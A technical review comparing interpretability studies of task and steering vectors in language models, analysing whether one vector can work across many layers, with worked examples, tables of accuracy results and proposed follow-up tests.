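| Names, with the trained vector for layer 20 | 64% | 93% |
| Names, with a random vector instead | 0% | 0% |
| Random three-token sequences, with newly trained vectors (best layer) | 9% | 19% |

The 64% understates how often the model recovered the right person or place, because the failures from layer 15 include "Yangon" for "Rangoon", which is the same city, and "John Major" for "Major". Other failures are real mistakes but close to the original, such as "Peter Huber" for "Guenther Huber". A name's frequency in ordinary text mattered more than its number of tokens. For frequent names, the last token's activation was usually enough, but for rarer ones the model needed the sentence. Morand and colleagues conclude that the last token's activation doesn't generally store the entire name.

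To test whether Phi-2 can reproduce any tokens that came just before a given activation, not only names, Morand and colleagues replaced the names with random three-token sequences and trained new task vectors on them. Low accuracy without the sentence is not surprising, because the model could never have memorised these sequences. With the sentence, the model only had to find the final token and copy it along with the two before it, but it managed this at most 19% of the time. The trained vector for names therefore seems to rely on an ability specific to names. This makes it more plausible that one vector could call on the same ability from different layers, but the experiment didn't test that.

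In this experiment, the activation from layer 20 does work at the bottom of Phi-2, where the model normally receives embeddings. Morand and colleagues take this as evidence that representations of names are "layer-agnostic", meaning that the model can process them whichever layer they come from.

But each source layer has its own θₗ in these results, so if activations from layer 6 need a different instruction from those of layer 20, training can supply it. From the embedding of a name's last token alone, Phi-2 recovered 33% of names without the sentence, compared with 64% from layer 20. The embedding of "t" contains little about "Mandelbrot", so no task vector is likely to do very well with it. A single vector for all layers would have to match the accuracies of these separately trained vectors.

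### One vector for names from every layer

Morand and colleagues tried using a single vector, θ₂₀, the vector for layer 20, to read activations from other layers of Phi-2. The vectors for different layers are not particularly similar, so if this worked, it would mean that quite different vectors can serve as the same instruction to the model.

They demonstrate this on the sentence "The City of Lights iconic landmark", by decoding the activation of every word at several depths. The table shows the text that Phi-2 generated from layers 6 to 32:

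| Source layer | The | City | of | Lights | iconic | landmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | P-1 | City | City | City of Lights | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 11 | The | City | City of | Paris, the City of Light | iconic | iconic landmark |
| 21 | B. | City | City of | City of Lights | iconic | landmark |
| 26 | M | City | City of | Paris | Paris | landmark |
| 32 | The | The City | City of | Paris | Eiffel Tower's iconic | Eiffel Tower |

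At first sight, this is encouraging, because the activation of "Lights" yields a sensible name at every depth.

However, the paper also has a table for the same sentence that uses the separate vector for each source layer, and the generated text there is the same in all 30 of these cells. Some agreement is expected. If the activation of "Lights" at layer 26 clearly encodes Paris, then any vector that prompts the model for a name should produce "Paris". The agreement on the word "The" is harder to explain, because "The" doesn't refer to anything. The outputs "P-1", "B." and "M" look like arbitrary guesses, and vectors that are not very similar should produce different guesses at least occasionally.

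If both tables are labelled correctly, θ₂₀ can replace the other vectors on this sentence and produce identical output, including the mistakes. But both tables may show the output of the same vectors. If those were the separate vectors for each layer, the experiment with θ₂₀ is missing from the paper. If they were θ₂₀ in both cases, the demonstration is still valid, but there are no results from the separate vectors to compare it with. The tables alone are not enough to determine which of these is true.

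Even if we take this one sentence at face value, we can't calculate an accuracy from it, because most of its words are not names and have no correct answer. The October 2025 version of the paper gives no exact-match figure for θ₂₀ on any layer other than its own. The claim that the task vectors "generalize well to other layers" depends on the reader's impression of this table.

Morand and colleagues could easily make a proper measurement, because they have already trained the vectors and have a test set. Phi-2 has 33 possible sources of activations, counting the embeddings and the 32 layers. Testing each of the 33 vectors on activations from each source would give a grid of 1,089 accuracies. They have already published the diagonal, where each vector is tested on the layer it was trained for. If θ₂₀ were nearly as accurate at every source as the vector trained for that source, one vector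 would be enough for this task. If its accuracy fell with distance, the grid would show how many vectors the model needs, and whether vectors trained on late layers work better on early layers than early-layer vectors work on late ones.

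## Why do vectors for different layers point in different directions?

Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors for the same behaviour become less similar as their source layers get farther apart, and the vectors that Morand and colleagues trained for different layers of Phi-2 were not very similar either. One explanation is re-expression, meaning that the layers between 10 and 20 may change the direction of anything added at layer 10, so the same instruction needs a different vector at layer 20. If so, someone who knew how these layers change directions could convert one vector into the other.

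The other explanation is that the vectors work through different mechanisms. A vector at layer 10 might make the model look up an answer. A vector near the last layer would come too late for that and might only raise the scores of some likely answers. In that case, no conversion would turn one vector into the other.

### An 80° rotation

In an invented model, each activation has two numbers. A vector added at layer 10 keeps its length but rotates by 80° on its way to layer 20. The vector that works at layer 10 is (1, 0), so it arrives at layer 20 as

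(cos 80°, sin 80°) = (0.17, 0.98)

If the later layers respond to this direction, (0.17, 0.98) is also the right vector to add at layer 20. Copying (1, 0) to layer 20 instead gives a cosine similarity to the needed direction of only

1 × 0.17 + 0 × 0.98 = 0.17

Multiplying the vector by 5.8 would make up for the lost strength, but it would also add 5.7 units at right angles to the needed direction, which could garble the text. Rotating (1, 0) by 80° before adding it at layer 20 would solve the problem.

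If each of the ten layers contributes 8°, the similarity falls slowly at first and then faster:

| Distance between the layers | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.17 |

This would explain why neighbouring layers have similar vectors. A pure rotation doesn't fit the transfer tests well, though, because it would make moving a vector to an earlier layer as harmful as moving it to a later one. The layer-20 vector added at layer 10, for example, would arrive 80° past the needed direction. But in real models, vectors often still worked when moved to earlier layers.

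Layers can also change a vector's direction without rotating it, because they add to the residual stream. They might keep (1, 0) and add (0, 5.7) to it. The sum, (1, 5.7), also points 80° away from (1, 0), so copying (1, 0) to layer 20 works as badly as it did with the rotation. But the layer-20 vector now works at layer 10. Scaled to length 1, it is (0.17, 0.98). If the layers always add 5.7 times the first number to the second, it reaches layer 20 as about (0.17, 1.97), which points in almost the same direction and is twice as long.

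### A linear map to the final layer

Yang and colleagues studied how later layers change a trained vector in Llama 3.1 8B, using the film reviews of SST-2. They tested whether all the layers after the injection layer, taken together, act on the vector θ like one matrix W:

(final activation with θ) − (final activation without θ) ≈ Wθ

This is far from obvious, because attention and multilayer perceptrons are both nonlinear. For each injection layer, they estimated W in three steps:

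1. Make noisy copies of θ by adding random vectors half as long as θ. (From θ alone, one could only learn what happens to θ.)
2. Run the model on film reviews with and without these copies, and record how the final activation of the last token changes.
3. Fit the matrix W that best predicts the changes.

To test W, they used it to design a new vector. If the equation holds, adding θ raises the score of the word "positive" by u₊·Wθ, where u₊ is that word's row in the unembedding matrix. The direction that most raises the combined score of "positive" and "negative" is therefore

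Wᵀ(u₊ + u₋)

Yang and colleagues scaled this vector to the length of θ and injected it at the same layer. At most layers, this gave about the same accuracy as injecting the trained vector. Results were similar in the other models, except at a few layers.

They then split W into two factors, W = QΣ. The matrix Σ stretches or shrinks vectors along perpendicular axes, and Q rotates the result and may also reflect it. Applying Q alone made θ point much more towards the words "positive" and "negative", especially for vectors from early layers. Multiplying an early vector by the unembedding matrix gave unrelated words before the rotation and task-related words after it. The rotation was strongest for injection at early layers and weakened with depth, until Q hardly changed θ and most of the effect came from the stretch.

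On this account, early and late vectors both end up promoting the label words. Late vectors already point towards those words, and the layers in between turn early vectors in that direction. This would also explain why early vectors take several layers to affect the model's provisional answers.

But SST-2 is an easy case for a linear map. If the change in the final activation were exactly Wθ, it would be the same for every query. Like a vector added after the last layer, this fixed shift can be enough for classification but not for antonyms. Yang and colleagues did not run this analysis on antonyms.

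The matrix W may also be poorly determined. It has 4,096 rows and columns, or about 17 million entries, but was fitted on at most 872 SST-2 prompts, the same ones used to train θ. If there was only one noisy copy per prompt, the data leave W undetermined in most directions. The new vector's accuracy shows that the fit captured something useful, but Q depends on all of W, including the parts that the data barely constrain.

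We also can't conclude much from the fading rotation alone, because a later injection leaves fewer layers to change the vector's direction, and none remain after the last layer. The names of the two factors, rotation and stretch, can mislead too, because an uneven stretch also changes a vector's direction. For example, stretching the second axis fivefold moves (1, 1) to (1, 5), which changes its direction by 34°.

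### How attention heads pass the vector on

The matrix W summarises the work of many components. Yang and colleagues attribute most of the effect to attention heads, and specifically to their value-output circuits. One part of a head sets how strongly it attends to each token. The value-output circuit determines what the head copies from those tokens, by multiplying their activations by a fixed matrix M. If the experimenter adds θ at the last token, the head's output there gains roughly

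c M θ

where c is the head's attention to that token. The head has turned θ into a different vector, Mθ, and added it to the residual stream.

To estimate how much of the effect comes from these circuits, Yang and colleagues computed Mθ for every head after the injection layer, summed the results, and scaled the sum to the length of θ. They then injected the scaled sum at the middle layer in place of θ. In Llama 3.1 8B, the scaled sum recovered much of the accuracy gain from θ. It also worked in four of the other seven models but failed in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 70B.

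This test is indirect even where it succeeds, because the sum includes the outputs of heads in late layers, but the model receives all of it at the middle layer, and the later heads then transform it again. Yang and colleagues also tried adding each layer's share at that layer, which is closer to a normal run but recovered less accuracy. They suspect the shares were hard to scale because activations differ in length.

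They also built a sum from the outputs of the multilayer perceptrons, which recovered far less accuracy than the heads' sum and added nothing when combined with it. But they computed these outputs by feeding θ alone into each perceptron. A perceptron is nonlinear, so its response to θ alone can be quite different from the change θ causes when added to a normal activation. This shortcut may explain the poor result.

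In a separate experiment, they removed heads. For each head after the injection layer, they multiplied the size of its output a by the sensitivity of the right answer's probability p to that output:

|a| × |∂p/∂a|

Setting the outputs of the top 10% of heads to zero reduced accuracy far more than removing a random 10%, in all eight models. The top heads are needed for the answer, but they might be just as necessary without the vector. Removing the same heads from runs with examples in the prompt would help test this.

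The location of the top heads is more specific to the vector. In every model, many of them were in the layers just after the injection layer, and five of the eight models had a second cluster near the final layer. Random heads attended mostly to the first token, and heads that do this often do nothing useful. The top heads attended more to the last few tokens, including the one that holds the vector, as we would expect if they read the vector and pass it on in another form.

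Perceptrons probably matter more in other cases. In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a study of refusal, blocking a vector's effect on either the value-output circuits or the perceptrons greatly weakened steering. Freezing the heads' attention to each token had little effect.

### One trained vector per layer for mathematics

If re-expression is right, a vector from layer 10 should have turned into something like the layer-20 vector by the time it reaches layer 20. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, because their map always ends at the final layer. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, using vectors they trained for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B (28 layers) and the instruction-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers).

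Each training run used one vector s at one layer, starting from zero, with the rest of the model frozen. The experimenters added s at every token, including those that the model generated. A maths solution can take many forms, so they did not train on fixed answers. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions y to a problem x and a program checks the final answers. The update follows the gradient

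average of a(x, y) ∇ log π(y | x), with a(x, y) = r(x, y) − b(x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability of the solution, r is its reward, and b is the average reward over all solutions to that problem. Suppose a right solution gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of 16 solutions are right. Then b is 0.25, so r − b is 0.75 for each right solution and −0.25 for each wrong one. The update changes s to make the right solutions more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

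The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The models sampled each token according to its probability, as in training.

| Vector | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.3% | 11.7% |
| Layer 0 | 35.1% | 21.0% |
| Layer 5 | 36.9% | 22.3% |
| Layer 10 | 37.2% | 23.4% |
| Best layer (16 in Qwen, 9 in Llama) | 40.1% | 24.7% |
| Layer 20 | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| Next-to-last layer | 36.9% | 20.1% |
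| Last layer | 29.4% | 14.7% |
| None, but all weights fine-tuned | 43.8% | 26.4% |

Most layers did about equally well. The main exceptions were the last layer and, in Qwen, layers 23 and 24, which reached only about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced this dip to the step that rescales activations at the start of layer 25. Adding a vector just after that step instead removed most of the dip.

Some of the gain has little to do with mathematics. Without any vector, Qwen scored 24.8% and Llama 21.5% when they always chose the most likely token instead of sampling. A vector could therefore produce much of the improvement, particularly in Llama, just by making the most likely tokens more probable, and it could probably do so from many layers. The single vectors still improved these scores, by up to 19 points in Qwen and 5 in Llama.

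### What a vector becomes at later layers

Sinii and colleagues ran the models with and without the vector sᵢ from layer i and recorded the difference between the activations at each later layer l. Call this difference the shift, Δ. They then computed two averages over many tokens:

consistency = average of cos(Δ, mean Δ)

match = average of cos(Δ, sₗ)

Consistency is high if the vector causes the same shift at every token. The match is high if the shift points the same way as the vector trained for layer l. Re-expression predicts a high match. For the vector from layer 10 of Qwen, the results were:

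| Layer where the shift was measured | 11 | 12 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Match with that layer's own vector | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The match was only moderate after one layer and close to 0 after nine. In Llama, the match after one layer was even lower, between 0.17 and 0.29 for every pair of neighbouring layers up to layer 17. Random directions would give about 0.02, so the shifts are somewhat related to the later vectors but point in very different directions.

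The consistency figures also show that a linear map only approximates the vector's effect. An exactly linear effect would have a consistency of 1, because every token would get the same shift. At 0.49, only about a quarter of the shift's squared length lies along the common direction. However, the two studies differ in method as well as task. Sinii and colleagues add their vector at every token, so each shift also includes what attention heads bring in from other steered tokens.

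A low match between vectors from different layers would mean little if each layer had many equally good vectors at right angles to each other. Sinii and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with more than 800 "orthogonal" vectors that made a model write code. They therefore trained more vectors at layers 14 and 15 of Qwen, requiring each to be perpendicular to the earlier ones at its layer. None was as accurate as the original, and accuracy fell with each additional vector. They conclude that an early layer's vector does not simply turn into the later ones, and that different layers rely on different learned mechanisms.

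The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second goes beyond the data. By layer 15, the layer-10 vector has produced a shift in the activations that has a match of only 0.21 with the vector trained for layer 15. Everything the later layers do depends on the activations they receive, so this shift must be enough to produce the layer-10 vector's accuracy of 37.2%, compared with 39.2% for the layer-15 vector. Evidently, a shift can work almost as well as a layer's own vector even when the two point in very different directions.

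The shift could work for either of two reasons. It varies between tokens, and this variation may do something that a fixed perpendicular vector can't. Or the shift may be much longer than layer 15's own vector. If it were five times as long, then even with a cosine of 0.21, its component along that vector would be slightly longer than the vector itself. The published figures are all cosines, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. To tell them apart, one could remove the part of the shift that lies along the layer-15 vector and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

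The comparison also lacks a baseline for how similar two vectors would be if they were trained separately for the same layer. When Yang and colleagues repeatedly trained vectors for one task and layer, the vectors were only moderately similar. If two vectors for layer 11 of Qwen had a similarity of about 0.5, a match of 0.51 for the shift from layer 10 would be as high as we could expect. The test with perpendicular vectors doesn't settle this, because a vector can be far from parallel to the original without being perpendicular to it.

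### The last two layers

The clearest evidence that vectors for different layers work by different mechanisms comes from a vector that Sinii and colleagues added after Qwen's last layer, where it could only change the scores of tokens. Its main effect was to raise the score of "To" at the first token of the solution. Solutions that begin with "To" presumably continue with something like "To solve this problem", which leads the model to work step by step.

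Sinii and colleagues tested this by removing the vector and starting the solution with "To". Accuracy rose by 10–11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector. In Llama, the corresponding word, "Step", also raised accuracy. When the model always chose the most likely token, adding the word worked better than adding the vector, possibly because the vector also affects every later token, where it may do harm.

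So this vector improves reasoning by changing the first word of the text. It doesn't act on any layer directly, and the improvement comes from how the unmodified model processes that word. A vector at layer 10 may have the same effect on the first word, but it can also change how the later layers process every token.

The vector for the next-to-last layer works differently from the last-layer vector because it also passes through the last layer. In Qwen, Sinii and colleagues added it at several points within the last layer. When it skipped the whole layer, it performed about as well as the last-layer vector. When it skipped only the attention heads and still went through the perceptron, it kept more than half of its gain. Also adding it to the value input of a single head recovered the rest.

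That head doesn't need to attend to any particular token. The weights cⱼ with which a head attends to different tokens always add up to 1, so if the experimenter adds s to the value input at every token, the head's output changes by

Σⱼ cⱼ M s = M s

whatever the individual weights are. (This ignores the rescaling before attention.) The head therefore just adds another fixed vector before the perceptron. A vector trained directly at that point did at least as well, with 38.8%. Besides "To", it promoted words such as "calculations" in place of "solution", which may keep the model from ending its answer too early.

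In Llama, the next-to-last vector kept about 70% of its gain when it skipped the attention heads, and no single head accounted for the rest. The perceptron was therefore more important in both models than Yang and colleagues' analysis suggests. Their vectors were applied to one token at a middle layer and only had to produce a short answer, so both results can be right.

### Similar effects at the final layer

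Although the vectors point in different directions, most of them change the final activation in a similar way. For each injection layer of Qwen, Sinii and colleagues averaged the change in the final activation over all tokens. The averages for any two injection layers from 0 to 26 had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75. These layers formed two groups, 0–17 and 18–26. The average for the last layer had a similarity of only about 0.21 to the others.

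This fits the idea that vectors from different layers converge on a shared effect. Training them all for the same reward does not fully explain the result, because the last-layer vector achieved much of that reward with a very different shift. The vectors could still produce the same average effect through different mechanisms.

One reason is that averaging removes whatever differs between tokens. Suppose a vector at layer 5 shifts the final activations of two tokens by (3, 1) and (3, −1), while a vector at layer 20 shifts them by (3, −1) and (3, 1). Both average shifts are (3, 0), so their cosine similarity is 1, even though the vectors have opposite effects on the second number at each token. If the first number makes the style more methodical and the second affects the calculation, the averages show that both vectors change the style in the same way, but not that they affect the calculation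 differently.

Different computations can also produce the same shift. The vector at layer 26 acts only through the last layer, while a vector at layer 5 passes through 22 layers, yet their average final shifts have a similarity of at least 0.75. Either the layers in between contribute little to the layer 5 vector's effect, or they contribute in ways that the average doesn't show. A comparison with random vectors of the same length would also help. If their final shifts were similar to each other too, the convergence would be a property of the model rather than of what the vectors had learned.

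On balance, the last-layer vector uses a different mechanism, while the vectors for earlier layers seem to produce a common effect in partly different ways. Each vector is unlikely to be just a rotated version of the previous one, at least for mathematics. A more direct test would measure the average shift that the layer-10 vector causes at layer 20, then add that shift as a fixed vector at layer 20 in a fresh run. If this worked as well as the vector trained for layer 20, re-expression would be enough to explain how both vectors work, however different they look. If it failed, the parts of the shift that vary between tokens would probably be essential.

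### What a task vector triggers in Gemma

A vector's direction and its similarity to other vectors don't show what it makes the model do. To investigate this, Kharlapenko and colleagues split task vectors from layer 12 of Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers, into the features of a sparse autoencoder. When they applied the autoencoder directly, it returned more than ten features per vector, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector worked less well than the original.

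They therefore adjusted the weight wᵢ of each feature by gradient descent to minimise

−log p(right answer) + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

The second term penalises every feature in use, so only features that help with the task keep a weight. This removed about 70% of the features and preserved the vector's effect on the task.

Some of the remaining features were what Kharlapenko and colleagues call task-execution features, which become active in ordinary text just before the model has to complete a task. The one for antonyms is active on "and" in "hot and cold", just before the antonym. In prompts with examples, about 90% of these features' total activation fell on the arrows, where the model predicts its answers. Adding a single feature to a zero-shot prompt improved performance on its own task and usually had little effect on unrelated ones.

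Kharlapenko and colleagues also found task-detection features, which work best at layer 11. These are active on the answers in the examples, where the text has just completed an instance of the task. When the researchers removed the detection features' directions, the matching execution features became much less active in most tasks. The researchers kept the heads' attention to each token fixed, so the change must have come from what the heads and perceptrons passed on.

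Vectors for neighbouring layers may also represent successive steps of one process, which neither re-expression nor separate mechanisms describes well. A direction at layer 11 can mark that an example of the task has occurred, and a direction at layer 12 can prepare the next answer. Both can make the model perform the task, but the layer-12 direction does not re-express the layer-11 direction, because the two features are active on different tokens and have different roles.

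Kharlapenko and colleagues traced in detail what activates the execution features, but for the layers after layer 12 they show mainly that the right answer becomes more probable. How those layers turn "prepare an antonym" and "hot" into "cold" matters most for using one vector at many layers, because a vector can only work at layers before this computation.

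## What is gained and lost by using one vector for all layers?

Morand and colleagues proposed a generalist vector, a single vector for all layers, to make their Entity Lens more practical. The Entity Lens decodes names from activations at any depth, so it needs 33 trained vectors for Phi-2. Neither they nor the other studies discussed here report training a generalist vector, so we can work out what it would save but not how accurate it would be.

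Morand and colleagues trained separate vectors because they wanted to find out which layers represent names best. If a vector trained for layer 6 recovers few names, the activations at that layer probably contain little about them. A shared vector could also recover few names there because it suits other layers better. Sharing one vector would make the Entity Lens more convenient, but the lens's results would be harder to interpret.

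### The savings

In a model with 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, such as Llama 3 8B, the costs for one task are:

| | One shared vector | One vector per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to store | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| Storage at two bytes per number | 8 KB | 256 KB |
| Training runs, for a trained vector | 1 | 32 |
| Layers to test, for an extracted vector | 1 | 32 |

Using one vector for all layers saves little storage, since separate vectors for every layer take up only 131,072 numbers, less than 0.002% of the model's eight billion weights. It also saves little work when the vectors are extracted, because one run over the example prompts can record the activations of all layers. The saving comes from not having to search for the best injection layer.

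For trained vectors, the amount of computation saved by using one vector for all layers depends on the task. Yang and colleagues trained and tested a vector on film reviews in 58 seconds in Llama 2 7B, so 32 runs, one for each layer, would take about half an hour. The mathematics vectors of Sinii and colleagues took far more computation. For each update to a vector, the model had to write 16 solutions to each of 128 problems, and covering every layer of both models took 60 training runs.

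However, someone who only needs the model to do a task can train one vector for the middle layer instead of searching for the best layer. This also means training 4,096 numbers in one run. In Sinii and colleagues' experiments, the middle layer did almost as well as the best layer in Qwen (40.0% at layer 14, compared with 40.1%) and two points worse in Llama (22.7% at layer 16, compared with 24.7% at layer 9). A generalist vector is more useful when a tool has to work at many depths, as the Entity Lens does, or when the best layer is hard to guess.

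Having fewer numbers to fit can also help when there is little training data. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention*, trained a vector Δ for layer 4 of Llama 3 8B on only ten word pairs per task. To limit overfitting, they added two penalties to the usual loss:

loss(Δ) + γ Σᵢ |Δᵢ| + λ Σₕ |Δₕ|

The first penalty sums the sizes of all 4,096 entries. The second divides Δ into 32 blocks, one per attention head, and sums their lengths, which favours vectors with many all-zero blocks. With both penalties, the model gave the exact French translation for 79.5% of test words and the exact antonym for 51.4%. Without them, the figures were 50.4% and 37.1%.

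So even a single vector can overfit ten examples, and 32 vectors trained together would have 32 times as many numbers to fit. Yang and colleagues may have had this problem even with more data. When they trained 40 vectors together, one for each of five token positions at eight layers, average accuracy was 51.39%, compared with 83.49% for one vector at the middle layer. Accuracy fell on capitals, capitalisation and antonyms, and Yang and colleagues suspect overfitting because these tasks are so simple.

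### Copying one vector into many layers

A shared vector could also be added at many layers in the same run. In the closest test of this, Yang and colleagues added a copy of the same function vector at every fourth layer of Llama 3.1 8B. According to their main results table, accuracy fell from 37.30% with one copy at layer 16 to 6.05% with all the copies. Separately trained vectors at those same layers reached 82.44%, about the same as one trained vector at layer 16.

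That table probably has two columns swapped. If so, the copies reached 31.88% and the trained vectors 86.43%. The copies did worse than a single injection either way, but they did very badly only if the columns are swapped.

Copying the vector to every fourth layer from 0 to 28 also changes the total strength, because the vector is added eight times. Unless Yang and colleagues scaled the copies down, the residual stream had received five full copies by layer 16 and all eight by layer 28. Function vectors are sensitive to such changes. When Brumley and colleagues changed the strength of theirs, the text became incoherent. We therefore can't tell from the experiment whether the vector was wrong for some of the layers or too strong in total. Adding an eighth of the vector at each layer would help distinguish the two.

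Yang and colleagues also patched saved activations into every fourth layer, and accuracy fell from 37.80% to 19.18% (or 17.97%, if the columns are swapped). We can learn little from this about combining layers, because each patch overwrites the last token's activation. The patch at layer 28 erases the effect of all the earlier ones on the first answer token, so the result should be the same as patching at layer 28 alone. The saved activation at that layer largely encodes the answer to the dummy query, which is often right by chance on the four classification tasks. If that answer were always wrong on the other three tasks, average accuracy would be a little over 20%, close to what they measured.

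Trained vectors at many layers avoid these problems, but they helped only slightly. Even if the higher figure of 86.43% is correct, eight vectors scored only three points higher than one. Yang and colleagues got similar results with vectors at every second or every eighth layer.

### Why separately made vectors can interfere

Nguyen and colleagues argue that intervening at several layers can make the later vectors less effective, because the earlier ones have already shifted the activations. They use this to justify intervening at one layer, but they don't compare that with a multi-layer version of their own method. They cite function vectors as an example of a multi-layer intervention, but Todd and colleagues sum attention head outputs from several layers and add the result at only one layer.

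Adding the differences extracted at several layers can count the same contribution more than once. Suppose a prompt with examples raises some quantity in the activation by 2 at layer 10, and the layers up to 20 leave it unchanged. The difference between the runs with and without examples is then 2 at both layers. Adding the layer-10 difference to a new run already produces the right value at layer 20, so adding the layer-20 difference as well brings the total increase to 4 instead of 2.

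*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad, 2026) avoids this double counting. They made vectors for six occupations, such as corporate lawyer and cashier, by subtracting a model's activations under its default prompt from those under a prompt that assigns the role. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they steered at layers 19 to 21. At the first of these layers, they added a vector whose length was set relative to that of a typical activation. At each later layer, they added only what was still needed to reach that layer's target.

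If all three layers used the same direction, a strength of 30% would work out like this:

| Layer | Typical activation length | Target length of the steering | Length added at this layer | Total if each layer added its full target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 102.1 | 30.6 | 30.6 | 30.6 |
| 20 | 120.8 | 36.2 | 5.6 | 66.9 |
| 21 | 149.7 | 44.9 | 8.7 | 111.8 |

By layer 21, adding full vectors at every layer would bring their total to 75% of the activation's typical length, instead of 30% with the rule. Under the rule, the two later additions mostly keep the total in proportion as the activations grow. Injecting a shared vector at every layer in this way would be close to injecting it once at the first layer and adding small amounts later.

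At this strength, the share of Qwen's answers that fully expressed the assigned role rose from 9.3% to 32.0%. Random vectors of the same size had no clear effect. But Sampedro Mazon and colleagues did not include full vectors at all three layers among their main conditions, so the result doesn't show how much the rule helps. The rule also assumes that the earlier vector reaches the next layer intact. It doesn't correct for how the layers in between respond to that vector, the problem that concerns Nguyen and colleagues.

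Joint training can also correct for that. If all the vectors are present during training, the gradient for the layer-20 vector is computed from activations that the earlier vectors have already shifted. This may be why Yang and colleagues' trained vectors still worked at eight layers.

### Single layers, ranges and all layers

Using more layers often makes steering stronger. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) studied models that generate images and text with the same weights. For a concept such as emotion, they took 100 pairs of sentences like "a chef is happy" and "a chef is sad", or pairs of edited images, and averaged the difference in activations at each layer. They tried the resulting vectors at single layers, at ranges of neighbouring layers and at all layers.

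Steering a range of layers had a stronger effect than steering a single layer, and Zeng and colleagues used ranges for their main experiments. A range covered four layers in two of the models and eight in the third, which has twice as many layers. They preferred ranges to steering all layers because a range also shows where in the model text and images share a direction. This preference came from their research question, so it isn't evidence that steering all layers works worse.

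The advantage of ranges may again come from total strength. Each layer had its own vector of length 1, and one multiplier applied to all of them. If the vectors at four neighbouring layers had a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other, their sum would have a length of

√(4 + 12 × 0.8) ≈ 3.7

so the range would be almost four times as strong as one layer at the same multiplier. Extra strength also has a price. In text, the concept was most visible at 40% of the highest strength tested, where fluency had already dropped to about three quarters of its normal level. Beyond that, fluency collapsed. A fair comparison would give each option its own best strength and judge the steering at equal fluency.

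In Sinii and colleagues' mathematics experiments, training sets the length of each vector, so the results don't depend on a multiplier chosen by hand. With a separate vector at each layer, all trained together, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 42.9% and Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.8%. This closed most of the gap between the best single vectors (40.1% and 24.7%) and full fine-tuning (43.8% and 26.4%).

These scores come from sampling. When the model always chose the most likely token instead, several single-layer vectors did as well as the full set. Sinii and colleagues suggest that a single vector acts on the right mechanisms but can't put enough probability on the best tokens.

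Small chances of error add up over a long solution. If each sampled token has a 0.1% chance of ruining the solution, a 500-token solution has a 61% chance of avoiding such an error (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Halving the chance per token to 0.05% raises this to 78%. A model that always picks the most likely token doesn't make these sampling errors, so vectors that only make them rarer would not help it.

If this explanation is right, the extra vectors mainly made the model more consistent, which may not require a different direction at every layer. But total strength is unlikely to be the full explanation, because training could have made a single vector longer. A useful next test would be to train one vector that is added at every layer and compare it with the full set of vectors under sampling.

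However, vectors trained jointly across layers interact, which makes it hard to attribute an improvement to any one layer. Sinii and colleagues therefore trained single-layer vectors for most of their analysis.

### Four ways to share a vector

There are at least four ways to build a vector for use at any one of many layers. They differ in how much they adapt to each layer:

| Design | What is added at layer l | Numbers to store for 32 layers |
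|---|---|---|
| Reuse the vector made for layer k | αvₖ | 4,096 |
| Train one vector with the layer drawn at random | θ | 4,096 |
| Share a direction, fit a strength per layer | αₗv | 4,128 |
| Share a vector, fit a linear map per layer | Mₗv | 4,096, plus 16.8 million per map |

Reusing one layer's vector at other layers takes the fewest resources of the four designs, and it is the only one that several studies have tested directly. In those tests, vectors often worked at earlier layers than the one they came from but lost most of their effect at much later ones.

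Random-layer training would reward the vector for working at every layer. At each step, the experimenter would draw a layer l, add θ there, and update θ to reduce the loss. Over many steps, this minimises

average over l, x and y of −log p(y | x, θ added at layer l)

Training one vector at several layers can find solutions that reusing a vector from a single layer misses. In the earlier invented model with activations (a, b), the layers between 10 and 20 add a to b, and the later layers respond only to b. The vector from layer 10 had no effect at layer 20. The score rises fastest in the direction (1, 1) at layer 10 and (0, 1) at layer 20. Training on both layers would move θ towards the average of these directions, (0.5, 1), which raises the score by 1.5 at layer 10 and by 1 at layer 20.

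The same procedure fails if the two layers' updates push θ in opposite directions. For example, if the layers between 10 and 20 reversed the sign of b, the updates would cancel and θ would stay near zero.

Real layers probably lie between these extremes. As a rough guide, suppose that each of 32 layers has one ideal vector of length 1, that any two of these vectors have cosine similarity c, and that training ends up at their average. The average then has a cosine similarity of

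√((1 + 31c) / 32)

with each layer's ideal vector. For c = 0.2 this is 0.47, and for c = 0.5 it is 0.72. So a shared vector can be much closer to each layer's vector than those vectors are to one another. This may be too pessimistic, because a layer can have several quite different vectors that work, and training could look for ones that suit many layers.

No vector added after the final layer can make the model look up an antonym, so the loss there stays high for any θ. The gradient of that loss would keep pulling θ towards the most common answers, possibly making θ less effective at earlier layers. It would be sensible to leave the last layers out for such tasks, which means giving up on one vector for every layer.

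Random-layer training would also not reduce total training in proportion to the number of runs. Yang and colleagues trained each vector on at most 1,000 examples, counting repeats. Splitting those among 32 layers would leave about 31 per layer, so a shared vector might need a much longer run.

Using one vector for all layers looks more promising for the Entity Lens, because the same layers process the task vector regardless of which layer the activation comes from. Training would just mix activations from all 33 source layers.

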